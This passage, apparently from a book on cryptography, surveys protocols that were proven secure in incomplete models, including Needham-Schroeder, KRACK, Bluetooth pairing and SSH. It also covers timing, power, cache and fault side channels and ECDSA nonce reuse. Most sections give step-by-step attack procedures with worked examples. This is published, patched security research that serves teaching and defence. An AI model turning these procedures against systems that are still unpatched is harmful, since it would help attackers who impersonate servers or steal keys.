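A server that offers TLS 1.3 can be at risk if it uses the same RSA key with an older version. An attacker who could use the older version to produce a signature quickly enough could impersonate the server in a TLS 1.3 connection. Patton and Shrimpton (2018), in *Partially Specified Channels*, also analyzed how TLS 1.3 protects messages and found that its security depends crucially on details that the standard leaves to programmers.

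## Protocols proven secure in a model that left something out

The padding attacks on TLS exploited the receiver's reaction to a malformed message, which most security models had ignored. When a proof covers a whole protocol, in which several parties exchange messages, its model can omit more, such as a dishonest participant or when a device starts using a new key.

### An insider in the Needham-Schroeder protocol

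In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. It takes three messages once they have each other's public keys.

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a nonce, here a fresh random number, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob sends back Alice's nonce and a new one of his own, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice returns Bob's nonce, encrypted with Bob's key.

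Only Bob can read the first message, so Alice concludes from the return of her nonce that she is talking to him. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice from the third message. In 1989 researchers analyzed the protocol with a formal logic and treated the two nonces as secrets that only Alice and Bob knew. But the logic covered only trustworthy participants, not a user who takes part under his own name and misuses what he learns.

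*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) considered such an insider, here called Ivan. The attack begins when Alice contacts Ivan for an ordinary purpose.

1. Alice sends Ivan her name and nonce, encrypted with Ivan's key.
2. Ivan decrypts them, encrypts them again with Bob's key, and sends them to Bob as if he were Alice.
3. Bob replies with both nonces, encrypted with Alice's key. Ivan cannot read this message, so he forwards it to Alice.
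4. Alice takes it for Ivan's reply. She decrypts it and sends Bob's nonce to Ivan, encrypted with Ivan's key.
5. Ivan encrypts Bob's nonce with Bob's key and sends it to him.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, and Ivan knows both nonces. Earlier authors had suggested using the nonces to authenticate later messages. If Bob is a bank that does so, Ivan can order it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

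Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects a reply from Ivan, so she rejects one that names Bob. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) checked the repaired protocol in a small system with a program called FDR, then proved that if the small system is secure, so is one of any size. The analysis excluded attacks that depend on the encryption method. With a malleable scheme such as ElGamal, Ivan might be able to change Bob's name to his own without decrypting the message.

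### A TLS client connected to itself

Names were also missing from one part of TLS 1.3. Two devices that already share a secret key can use it instead of certificates, and each shows it knows the key by computing a MAC over the handshake. Researchers had proved the TLS 1.3 handshake secure by hand and with automated tools, but in 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack they called Selfie. The proofs had assumed that one party always uses a given key as the client and the other as the server. The standard did not require this, and in some networks every device plays both roles.

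Suppose Alice shares a key with Bob, and her device both makes and accepts connections.

1. Alice's client sends its opening message to Bob. The attacker intercepts it and sends it back to Alice.
2. Alice's server assumes that the message came from Bob and replies with a MAC.
3. The attacker sends this reply to Alice's client, which finds that the MAC is correct.
4. The client sends its own MAC, which the attacker also sends back, and Alice's server accepts it.

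The attacker doesn't learn the key and cannot read the traffic, but Alice connects to her own machine while believing she has reached Bob. If she tries to back up a file to Bob's machine, the copy ends up on her own. Using a different key in each direction or tying both parties' names to the key prevents the attack. Later IETF guidance restricts each shared key to one client and one server.

### Signatures that fit a second key

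In the standard security game for signatures, the adversary tries to forge a signature under an honest user's public key. The game doesn't cover creating a new public key that verifies an existing signature. In 1999 Simon Blake-Wilson and Alfred Menezes used this method, called duplicate-signature key selection, to attack a key agreement protocol. The attacker claims Alice's signature as their own, so Bob believes he shares a key with the attacker when he shares it with Alice.

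With RSA the trick is easy. In the earlier example of a full-domain hash signature, 28 was a valid signature on a message with hash 7 under the key N = 33, e = 3. Suppose an attacker wants 28 to also be a valid signature on another message, whose hash is 17. Since 28³ = 21,952 leaves 17 when divided by 205, the attacker publishes the key N = 205, e = 3. They know the factors of 205 are 5 and 41, so they can compute the matching secret key. With numbers of realistic size, the attacker instead picks primes for which discrete logarithms are easy to compute and solves for the exponent e.

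In August 2015 Andrew Ayer found that this would have defeated a draft of the protocol for Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates for websites. A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular web address, so the service has to check that an applicant controls the address.

1. The real owner of a site applies for a certificate. Let's Encrypt sends a random token, and the owner signs it and publishes the signature in the site's public address records.
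2. The attacker applies for a certificate for the same site and receives a different token.
3. The attacker copies the owner's signature and constructs a key under which it is valid for the new token.
4. The attacker presents this key as their own. Let's Encrypt finds a valid signature in the site's records and issues the certificate.

With that certificate, the attacker could impersonate the site. The designers fixed the protocol before the service issued its first certificate. An applicant now publishes the token together with a hash of their public key, so an attacker cannot substitute another key. More generally, a signer can prevent this kind of attack by including the public key in what they sign. Some designers now claim that their signature schemes also protect against dishonestly chosen keys. The claims about HAWK that Dao refuted were of this kind.

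### Half of each Bluetooth key

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange on an elliptic curve. Each device sends the other a public point with two coordinates, x and y. To detect an attacker who has replaced the points, both devices hash the exchange and display six digits of the result, and the user checks that the digits match. The designers wanted an attacker to have at most one chance in a million of going undetected.

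In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved this method secure in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*. The proof did not need a random oracle, but it covered a version of the protocol that hashes both points in full, while real devices hash only the x-coordinates. Koblitz and Menezes attribute the discrepancy to Lindell treating the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates.

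In 2018, Biham and Neumann turned this discrepancy into an attack in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*. The points of the curve satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b, but the formulas for adding points do not contain b. A device that doesn't check that points satisfy this equation will therefore also calculate with points from a curve with a different b. Adding a point with y = 0 to itself gives the curve's equivalent of zero, so multiplying the point by an even number gives zero and multiplying it by an odd number gives the point back.

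1. Each device sends its public point, and the attacker changes the y-coordinate of both points to 0.
2. The devices hash the x-coordinates, which have not changed. The six digits match, and the user confirms them.
3. Each device multiplies the point it received by its own secret number.
4. If both secret numbers are even, both devices get zero and derive the same key from it, and so can the attacker.

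This happens in a quarter of all pairings, and the other pairings fail. An attacker who stays between the devices for the whole connection can succeed half the time. The first device sends a check value near the end of the pairing, and the attacker can use it to tell whether that device's result was zero or the altered point. The attacker then only has to guess which of the two results the second device has.

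Biham and Neumann found that the attack worked on Android and on chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel. The Bluetooth specification had said that devices "should" protect themselves against invalid points, and offered three ways to do so. Most manufacturers chose to change the secret number often, which does not stop an attack that needs only one pairing. Rejecting points with y = 0 is not enough either, because an attacker can use other false points and still succeed a quarter of the time. The reliable fix is to check that each point satisfies the curve's equation. By the time Biham and Neumann (2019) published their final version, the vendors had released patches and the specification had changed.

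Fischlin and Sanina, in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, point out a second mismatch between Lindell's proof and the standard. Lindell identified each session by its two public points, but the standard lets devices reuse their points in several pairings. Strictly speaking, his theorem does not guarantee that the real protocol works correctly even when nobody attacks it.

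Koblitz and Menezes list several other protocols that failed because nobody checked an incoming value. One was an ISO standard that lets a security chip sign anonymously. It did not require a check that the chip's credentials were not just the group's identity element, which is the number 1 in the ElGamal example. Anyone could therefore produce valid signatures on a chip's behalf.

### The encrypted length in SSH

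People use Secure Shell (SSH) to log in to remote computers. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) showed that SSH's encryption method was insecure and proved that several modified versions were secure. A later internet draft (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2005) listed the attacks that the modified encryption would "provably resist", including "reaction-based" attacks, in which the attacker watches how the receiver responds.

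In the model behind the proof, each ciphertext reached the receiver whole, and the receiver returned either a message or an error. In practice, data arrives in pieces. An SSH packet begins with an encrypted four-byte length field. The receiver decrypts the first block, reads the length, and waits for that many bytes before it checks the MAC.

*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) showed how to use this behavior to decrypt messages sent in CBC mode, the default at the time.

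1. Record a ciphertext block from the connection, and send it to the receiver as the first block of a new packet.
2. The receiver decrypts the block and treats its first four bytes as a length.
3. Send more data, a little at a time, until the receiver reports a MAC error and closes the connection. The amount sent reveals the length.
4. XOR the length with the first four bytes of two known ciphertext blocks, the one that preceded the new packet and the one that originally preceded the target. The result is the first four bytes of the original text.

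The attack usually fails because OpenSSH, the most popular SSH program, rejects packet lengths above 2¹⁸ bytes, so the first 14 of the 32 bits must be zeros. A random block passes this check with probability 2⁻¹⁴, and the attacker then learns 14 bits of the text. The packet must also fill a whole number of 16-byte blocks, which fixes another four bits. A random block passes both checks with probability 2⁻¹⁸, or about once in 262,000 attempts, and the attacker then recovers all 32 bits. Each attempt ends the connection, as CERT/CC, which coordinates security warnings, noted in its advisory. The attack is therefore most useful against text that a program resends each time it reconnects.

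In a press report carried by CGISecurity (2009), Paterson blamed flaws in the standards that define SSH, so the fault was not simply a mistake by OpenSSH's programmers. The attack also works against a CBC version of SSH that the 2002 proof covered, and Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, say that the attack "partially" invalidates the earlier analysis. They proved that SSH with counter mode is secure in a new model, in which ciphertext arrives in pieces and the receiver has to decrypt the length first.

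In counter mode, which GCM also uses, the mask on each block depends on its position in the stream. If an attacker moves a block, the receiver removes a different mask, and the attacker learns nothing about the original text from the resulting length. Administrators were slow to switch. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, by Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, reports that internet scans in late 2015 and early 2016 still found 130,980 OpenSSH servers vulnerable to the 2009 attack.

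### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

WPA2 encrypts the traffic on most Wi-Fi networks. A phone and a router that both know the network's password use a four-message handshake to agree on a fresh key.

1. The router sends a random number.
2. The phone sends back a random number of its own. Both sides combine the two numbers with the shared secret to get the new key.
3. The router confirms that it has the key.
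4. The phone installs the key, meaning that it starts to encrypt with it, and sends a confirmation.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof for the 802.11i handshake. Vanhoef (2017) recounts in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved that the new key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption is secure. The encryption needs a different nonce for every packet, so a device counts upward from zero after it installs the key. The handshake models left out when a device should install the key and how often.

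Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens exploited this omission in an attack called KRACK. The attacker sits between the phone and the router and does not need the password.

1. Relay the first three messages, but block the fourth. The phone has already installed the key and starts to send encrypted packets.
2. The router receives no confirmation, so it sends the third message again.
3. Pass this message on to the phone, which installs the same key again and sets its count back to zero.
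4. Record the next packets, which the phone encrypts with nonces it has already used.

An attacker who knows the contents of one packet can then decrypt another that has the same nonce. The theorem about the handshake remains true, because the attacker never learns the key. The flaw was worse in some versions of Android and Linux, which erased the key from memory after installing it and so installed an all-zero key the second time. Phones can also reuse nonces without an attack, if radio noise destroys the fourth message.

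Vanhoef found the problem in code he had read many times. While checking a claim for another paper, he looked at the line that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program ran it twice.

The obvious repair, making sure that a device never installs the same key twice, proved difficult. The IEEE, which maintains the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a countermeasure, but *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) got around it by combining handshake messages with the messages devices use when they wake from a power-saving mode. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that the standard needed a formal model. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) provided one, using the automated prover Tamarin. The model includes the power-saving mode and lets the attacker exploit repeated nonces. It reproduces KRACK when there are no countermeasures, and the keys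 provably stay secret when it includes some of the countermeasures Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed.

### Secure parts that are insecure together

WPA2's encryption was secure as long as no nonce repeated under the same key. The handshake was supposed to ensure this, but its proof showed only that the key was secret. Two proofs can be combined only if each one establishes what the other assumes, and people who analyze the parts separately may not notice that nobody has proved the connecting step. Cremers and colleagues had to model several of WPA2's mechanisms together because those mechanisms share nonces and counters. The standard is also more than 3,000 pages long.

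The parts of a system can also interfere with each other through its user. Besides comparing digits, Bluetooth offers a passkey mode, in which the user types a six-digit number into one or both devices. In 2021 von Tschirschnitz and colleagues published an attack that combines the two modes. The attacker pairs with one device by comparison, which makes that device display six digits, and pairs with the other by passkey, using the same digits. The user sees a number on one screen and a request for a number on the other, types the number in and confirms, which leaves both devices paired with the attacker.

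Lindell's proof covers only the comparison mode, so it doesn't apply to this attack. Fischlin and Sanina conclude from the attacks that the full set of Bluetooth modes does not authenticate devices. They prove the weaker claim that two devices' later connections are secure if no attacker interferes when they first pair and users turn off the older compatibility features.

In July 2025 Robert Merget and colleagues described Opossum, an attack on servers that support two ways of starting TLS. A browser normally starts TLS immediately. In an older method, which some servers still supported, the client first sends an unencrypted request that asks to switch to TLS, and the server answers that request after the switch.

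1. A browser starts an ordinary TLS connection. The attacker holds it back and connects to the same server by the older method, with an unencrypted request for a page of the attacker's choice.
2. The server agrees to switch to TLS, and the attacker connects the browser to it. The server's certificate is genuine, so the handshake succeeds.
3. The browser asks for the page it wants, but the server first answers the attacker's request.
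4. The browser displays the attacker's choice as if it were the page it asked for, and each later answer is also one request behind.

The attacker does not read or change anything that TLS protects. TLS guarantees that the browser and the server receive each other's encrypted data intact, but not that they agree on what came before that data. The developers of Apache, a widely used web server, responded by removing the older method.

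## Timing, power, cache and fault attacks

Most attacks on TLS, SSH and Wi-Fi worked by changing or rearranging messages. Lucky Thirteen relied on the time a server took to answer, which is not part of any message. Computers have many other side channels, including the power they draw and the parts of memory they use.

A standard security model cannot express these attacks. In the IND-CCA game, for example, the adversary receives only the challenger's answers, so two programs that always give the same answers are identical in the model, even if one runs longer when a key bit is 1. Bonneau and Mironov, in *Cache-Collision Timing Attacks Against AES*, write that a cipher in theory turns a key and a plaintext into a ciphertext C, while a real cipher produces a pair (C, t), where t is any other information the device leaks. Designers traditionally assumed that devices expose nothing beyond the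 specified inputs and outputs, as Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) note in *Introduction to differential power analysis*.

### Recovering a key from running times

Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that running times can reveal an entire secret key. RSA and Diffie-Hellman both raise a number y to a secret power x modulo n. A simple program goes through the bits of x one at a time, squaring an intermediate result at every bit and multiplying it by y only if the bit is 1. The time a multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied.

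The attacker knows y and n, and measures the total time for many values of y. Suppose they have already found the first few bits of x. For each y, they can repeat the victim's calculation up to that point and work out how long the next multiplication should take if the next bit is 1. They subtract that time from each total. If the victim did the multiplication, this removes one source of variation, so the remaining times vary less. Otherwise it adds unrelated variation.

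For example, suppose the multiplication would take 1, 1, 3 and 3 microseconds for four values of y. If the totals are 10, 11, 12 and 13, subtracting the multiplication times leaves 9, 10, 9 and 10. These are closer together than the totals, so the bit is probably 1. If the totals are 11, 12, 11 and 12, subtracting leaves 10, 11, 8 and 9, which are further apart, so the bit is probably 0.

Kocher tested the method on the RSAREF library on a 120-MHz computer. A multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of only 12 microseconds. With 250 timings, the comparison favored the correct guess over an incorrect one 88.5% of the time. An attacker can recover from a wrong guess because their calculation then no longer matches the victim's, so later subtractions stop reducing the variation and the attacker knows to go back.

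Random delays are as weak a defense here as in TLS, since the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. Kocher preferred blinding. Before decrypting with RSA, the device multiplies the ciphertext by rᵉ for a secret random r, and afterward divides the result by r. This relies on the same malleability that Bleichenbacher exploited. The attacker does not know which number the device is decrypting, so they cannot predict its multiplications. Kocher cautioned that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

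### Power traces

A chip's power consumption depends on the instructions it runs and the data it handles. In *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun measured it by putting a small resistor in the power line. In 1999 suitable recording equipment cost less than $400. A single recording, called a trace, can break a carelessly written program. If squarings and multiplications look different in the trace, the attacker can read the secret exponent from their order.

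Differential power analysis finds effects too small to see in a single power trace. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated it on DES, an older block cipher with a 56-bit key. DES scrambles data in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight small tables, and six key bits go into the input of each table.

1. Record the power traces and ciphertexts of many encryptions.
2. Guess the six key bits that enter one table in the last round. There are 64 possibilities.
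3. For each ciphertext, use the guess to calculate one bit that the chip handled at the start of that round.
4. Average the traces for which this bit is 1, average the others, and subtract one average from the other.

If the guess is right, the difference has spikes at the moments when the chip handled that bit, but a wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random and leaves the difference nearly flat. Repeating this for all eight tables gives 48 key bits, and the attacker can try all 256 combinations of the remaining eight bits.

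The spikes were clear with 1,000 power traces, and a refined version of the attack needed fewer than 15 for most smart cards. Kocher and colleagues extracted keys from almost 50 different products. Shielding the chip or adding noise increases the number of traces an attacker needs, but cannot eliminate the signal.

### AES tables in the cache

A cache attack needs only a program running on the victim's computer, with no measuring equipment. The cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Reading from it takes about 0.3 nanoseconds, while reading from main memory can take 50 to 150. Programs cannot read each other's data in the cache, but they compete for space in it.

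Fast AES software looks up precomputed values in tables. It first XORs each plaintext byte with a key byte and uses the result as a position in a table, so anyone who knows the plaintext and the position can calculate the key byte. When NIST chose AES, it stated that table lookups were "not vulnerable to timing attacks". *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) describes an attack that recovers the whole key.

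1. Fill the cache with the attacker's own data.
2. Trigger the encryption of a known plaintext.
3. Read the attacker's data back, timing each read. A slow read means that the encryption pushed this data out, which shows which part of a table it probably used.

The cache typically moves 16 table entries at a time, so the attacker learns only the first four bits of a position. If the plaintext byte begins with 0011 and the position with 1001, the key byte begins with 0011 ⊕ 1001 = 1010. Each encryption looks up 36 positions in each main table, and the attacker cannot tell these lookups apart. But a correct guess at the four key bits always predicts a part of the table that the encryption used, while a wrong guess predicts an unused part about one time in ten. With enough encryptions, the attacker can eliminate all the wrong guesses, then use the second round of AES to recover the remaining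 bits.

The attack on the OpenSSL library took 300 encryptions and 13 milliseconds. Tromer and colleagues also attacked Linux's disk encryption from an ordinary user's account. They needed 800 writes to an encrypted file, which took 65 milliseconds, followed by three seconds of analysis.

Daniel Bernstein independently found an attack that uses only the total encryption time. It needed about 2²⁷·⁵ (190 million) timings. In *AES cache timing attack* (Bernstein, 2005), he wrote that the timings gave him 105 of the 128 key bits and he then searched the remaining 2²³ keys. Bonneau and Mironov later reduced the number of timings to 2¹³, about 8,000, under optimal conditions. In *AES timing variability at a glance*, Bernstein rejected the claim that AES lookups could easily run in constant time.

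Many newer processors have instructions for AES, which make the tables unnecessary. But *AES gets swizzled* (2026) points out that programs written for WebAssembly, a format that lets web browsers run compiled code, cannot use those instructions, so their programmers have to implement AES themselves and avoid the tables. They can replace the lookups with logical operations, which is usually slow, or keep small tables in the processor's registers, where lookups do not involve the cache.

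### One faulty signature

A computation error can also reveal a device's key. Most RSA signers compute a signature modulo each of the two secret primes and then combine the two results, which is about four times faster than working modulo N. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, showed that an error in one of these results exposes the primes.

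With N = 143 = 11 × 13, e = 7 and the message 5, the correct halves are 4 modulo 11 and 8 modulo 13, which combine to give the signature 125. If a fault changes the 8 to a 9, the device outputs 48, which is 4 modulo 11 and 9 modulo 13.

The attacker raises 48 to the power 7 modulo 143 and gets 126 instead of 5. The difference, 126 − 5 = 121, is a multiple of 11 but not of 13, because the signature is correct modulo 11 but wrong modulo 13. The greatest common divisor of 121 and 143 is therefore 11, and the attacker has factored N. This calculation is fast even for real keys.

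Arjen Lenstra contributed this version, which needs only one faulty signature on a known message. The original attack also used the correct signature and took the difference between the two, 125 − 48 = 77, which also shares the factor 11 with N. If the signer doesn't use the time-saving shortcut, an attacker needs about 1,000 faulty signatures. Faults can come from software bugs, heat, power glitches or deliberate tampering. The proof for full-domain hash signatures doesn't cover these faults, because the signer in the security game never makes a mistake.

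The simplest remedy is for the device to check each signature with the public key before releasing it. But this may not be enough if the device also uses a common defense against timing and power attacks, which is to multiply at every step of the exponentiation and discard the result when the key bit is 0. Koblitz and Menezes point out that these dummy multiplications help an attacker who can cause faults. If the attacker causes a fault in a multiplication whose result is discarded, the signature is still correct and the device releases it. If the result is used, the fault makes the signature incorrect and the device withholds it. The attacker can therefore learn the key bit by seeing whether the device releases a signature.

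### Constant-time code and the compiler

The main software defense against timing and cache attacks is constant-time code, in which secret data never affects which instruction runs next, which memory addresses the program accesses, or how long an instruction takes.

For example, a program may have to choose between two values, a and b, according to a secret bit. To run the same instructions for either choice, it can turn the bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros and compute b ⊕ (mask AND (a ⊕ b)) instead of branching. With a = 0110 and b = 1011, a ⊕ b is 1101. A mask of 1111 gives 1011 ⊕ 1101 = 0110, which is a, and a mask of 0000 gives b.

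Programmers usually write in a language such as C, however, and a compiler chooses the processor's instructions. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) found that this had left several implementations of Kyber, including the official reference code, vulnerable to timing attacks. The programmers had avoided branches and memory addresses that depended on secrets, but to decode each bit of a message, the code divided a secret number by 3,329. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication, which on most processors takes the same time for every input. When a programmer asks for a smaller program, as is common for small devices, the compiler may instead use a division instruction, which takes longer for some numbers than for others.

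A second leak was in the step that protects Kyber against chosen-ciphertext attacks. After decrypting a ciphertext, the receiver encrypts the result again and compares the two ciphertexts. If they differ, the receiver continues with a fake key that looks random, so in the security model the attacker learns nothing. But the re-encryption also divides by 3,329, and the time this takes depends on the decrypted message. The attacker sends ciphertexts whose decryptions depend on a small part of the secret key, and uses the timing to tell which message the receiver decrypted.

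On a small ARM processor, Bernstein and colleagues recovered a key this way within four minutes, using 24,576 decryptions. Exploiting the first leak on a Raspberry Pi 2 took two to four hours and about 1.8 million decryptions. Both attacks succeeded in all ten trials. The maintainers of the affected libraries quickly released patches. The researchers also adapted Valgrind, a tool for testing programs, to detect variable-time instructions that operate on secrets. They ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations and found other potential leaks.

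### Processors that undermine constant-time code

Even perfect constant-time code relies on certain instructions always taking the same time. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that they don't on modern Intel and AMD processors, which adjust their clock speed to stay within power and temperature limits. Power consumption depends on the data, so the clock speed does too, and an attacker can measure the resulting difference in running time over a network.

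Wang and colleagues attacked SIKE a month before the mathematical attack that broke it. They sent inputs that made the calculation get stuck on zeros or not, depending on one bit of the key. The processor uses less power on zeros, so it ran faster when the calculation got stuck. Their program extracted full keys from Cloudflare's and Microsoft's constant-time implementations in 36 and 89 hours, respectively. According to Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack*, the countermeasures slowed the two implementations by 5% and 11%. The underlying effect is not specific to SIKE, and *Hertzbleed Attack* cites an Intel advisory that covers all Intel processors.

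*GoFetch*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, exploited another processor optimization, the prefetcher, which loads data into the cache before a program requests it. On Apple's M-series chips, the prefetcher also examines the data itself, and if a value looks like a memory address, it loads whatever is stored there. Suppose a program XORs the attacker's input with a secret and stores the result. The attacker can choose the input so that the result looks like an address only if a guess about the secret is right, then check the cache to see whether the prefetcher loaded data from that address. This can leak the secret even though the program followed the rule against using secrets as addresses.

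Chen and colleagues extracted keys from four constant-time implementations, including those of Kyber and Dilithium. The attacker must run a program on the same machine, and OpenSSL's developers replied that they do not try to protect against such attackers. The Kyber and Dilithium team agreed that running the code on the chip's other cores, which lack this prefetcher, could help until the hardware changes. Some Intel processors have a similar prefetcher that is harder to trigger. A December 2024 update on the *GoFetch* website reports new techniques for leaking information through it.

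### Proofs that allow for leakage

In 1999, Kocher and colleagues suggested that designers specify how much information a device may leak and build cryptography that stays secure despite that leakage. Reviewers would then check that the finished device leaks no more than that. Theorists later developed a similar idea, called leakage resilience.

Models of bounded leakage add one move to the security game. The adversary chooses any efficient function of the secret key with a short output, and receives that output. The function could describe a running time, a power reading or a leak that nobody has discovered yet, so one theorem can cover many side channels. The total output must be limited, for example to half the length of the key, because otherwise the adversary could ask for the whole key. For encryption, the adversary must also choose its functions before it sees the challenge ciphertext,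 because a function chosen afterward could decrypt the challenge and output one bit identifying the encrypted message. In 2009 Adi Akavia, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proved that Regev's LWE encryption scheme tolerates this kind of leakage.

A device in use for years could leak more information than any fixed total allows. So in 2008 Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak designed a stream cipher that keeps updating its secret state, which lets the limit apply to each step instead. Their proof assumes that each part of memory leaks only while the device is using it. That same year, other researchers recovered keys from a computer's memory chips after switching the power off.

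Engineers more often use masking, which splits each secret bit a into shares a₁ and a₂, with a₁ random and a₁ ⊕ a₂ = a. Neither share reveals anything alone. In 2003 Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner showed how to convert any circuit into a masked one that is provably secure against an attacker who can read a limited number of its internal values. To multiply two masked bits a and b, the device picks a random bit r and computes

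- c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ r
- c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ ((r ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁).

Together c₁ and c₂ give the product ab, but no single value in the calculation depends on a or b. However, if a compiler reorders the second line to compute a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ first, that value is always 0 when a and b are both 0, and is 1 half the time otherwise. The program still gives correct answers, but an attacker who can read this one value learns something about the secrets.

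Koblitz and Menezes call leakage resilience "woefully inadequate" as a model of side channels. A theorem may assume that at most half the bits of a key leak, but nobody can guarantee that no attack will exceed this limit. How much leaks depends on the chip's construction, the attacker's distance and other details outside the protocol. Koblitz and Menezes expect such theorems to give users a false sense of security, and see no alternative to ad hoc countermeasures. A leakage-resilient protocol is also likely to be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more opportunities.

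The power traces support this objection. A one-millisecond recording can contain 5,000 measurements, so a theorist cannot assume that the leak is shorter than a 56-bit key. The theorist can instead assume a limit on how much easier the leak makes the key to guess, but a laboratory can test that assumption only with the methods of analysis it knows.

Researchers have responded by looking for assumptions they can test in a laboratory. In 2013 François-Xavier Standaert, Olivier Pereira and Yu Yu proposed assuming, for symmetric encryption, that someone without the key can produce convincing imitations of a device's traces. The next year Jake Longo and colleagues showed how to distinguish the proposed imitations from real traces.

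The case for masking is stronger because its proofs can rely on noise, which engineers can measure. In 2014 Alexandre Duc, Dziembowski and Sebastian Faust proved that circuits secure against an attacker who reads a few exact values are also secure against one who receives every value with enough noise. With enough noise, the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares. This requires the shares to leak independently, but in hardware, signals that arrive at slightly different times can briefly combine two shares. Stefan Mangard and colleagues used this effect to attack masked AES chips in 2005. The following year Svetla Nikova, Christian Rechberger and Vincent Rijmen published a form of masking whose proof allows for these glitches.

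## Random numbers that fail by accident or by design

Masking hides a secret only if the bits mixed into it are random, and most security proofs also assume perfect randomness. A real computer collects a small amount of unpredictable data, such as the exact arrival times of keystrokes and network packets. It uses this data as the seed of a generator, a program that stretches the seed into as many random-looking bits as other programs request. Anyone who can guess the seed can run the same program and get the same bits.

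### One repeated nonce

The signature scheme ECDSA needs a new random number for every signature. Its public parameters include a point G on an elliptic curve, and the multiples of G form a group of n members. The signer keeps a number x secret and publishes the point xG. To sign a message with hash z, the signer does the following.

1. Pick a random nonce k between 1 and n − 1.
2. Compute the point kG, and call its first coordinate, modulo n, r.
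3. Compute s = (z + rx)/k modulo n. The signature is the pair (r, s).

Suppose the signer uses the same k for two messages, with hashes z₁ and z₂. Both signatures then contain the same r, so anyone can see that k was the same. Subtracting one equation for s from the other removes the unknown rx and leaves s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/k. The attacker therefore knows that

k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂),

and can rearrange the equation in step 3 to get the secret key, x = (s₁k − z₁)/r.

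DSA, an older scheme, uses the same equations with powers in place of multiples, so the ElGamal group modulo 23 works as an example. The secret x is 6, and the signer uses the nonce k = 3 twice, so r = 2³ = 8 both times. The rest of the arithmetic is modulo 11, the size of the group. Messages with hashes 8 and 2 give s = 4 and s = 2. The attacker computes k = (8 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 3, then x = (4 × 3 − 8)/8 = 4/8, which is 6 because 6 × 8 = 48 leaves 4 when divided by 11.

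Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, which was supposed to run only programs that Sony had signed. The hacker group fail0verflow presented the attack in Berlin in December 2010, in *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010). The signatures were inside encrypted files, so the group first exploited a memory error in one of the console's loading programs to get the decryption keys. In a forum post, Grieu (2011) explained that Sony had used the same secret random number in several signatures. According to a comment quoted in the same discussion, each signing key seemed to have its own fixed number, as if the programmers thought k was part of the key.

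Soon afterward another hacker used a similar method to find the console's master key and published it. A member of fail0verflow told BBC News, "There is no recovery from this" (*iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*). Sony could not update the lowest-level loading programs on consoles it had already sold, so those consoles would keep trusting the old key.

### Nine missing bits

An attacker can recover an ECDSA key from slightly predictable nonces, even if none repeats. *CVE-2024-31497* (Bäumer, 2024) announced such a flaw in PuTTY, a popular Windows SSH client. When PuTTY signed with P-521, the largest of NIST's standard curves, the first nine bits of every nonce were zero.

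For any guess at x, an attacker can compute the corresponding nonce for each signature, k = (z + rx)/s. A wrong guess gives an essentially random number, which starts with nine zero bits once in 512 times. The probability that a wrong guess does this for all 58 signatures is 2⁻⁵²². There are only about 2⁵²¹ possible keys, so the right one is probably the only one that gives nine leading zero bits every time. Lattice reduction, which also appeared in the repaired OAEP proof, finds this key without trying all the others. According to Bäumer, the attack needs roughly 60 signatures in practice.

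The flaw came from an attempt to avoid bad random numbers. According to LRQA's *Flaw in PuTTY P-521 ECDSA signature generation leaks SSH private keys*, PuTTY's developers did not trust any source of randomness on Windows in 2001. They computed each nonce for DSA by hashing the private key and the message with SHA-512. This gave 512 bits, more than DSA needed, and they wrote in a code comment that the result "won't be noticeably non-uniform". In 2017 they reused the code for P-521, which needs 521 bits. LRQA suspects that some users chose this curve because they took the larger number to mean more security, although it was the only curve that PuTTY handled insecurely.

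SSH encrypts the signatures, so an eavesdropper could not collect them, but a malicious server could. Some programmers had also used their keys to sign software changes and published the signatures. Updating PuTTY does not protect an old key, because an attacker may already have 60 signatures made before the update.

### Repeated nonces in GCM

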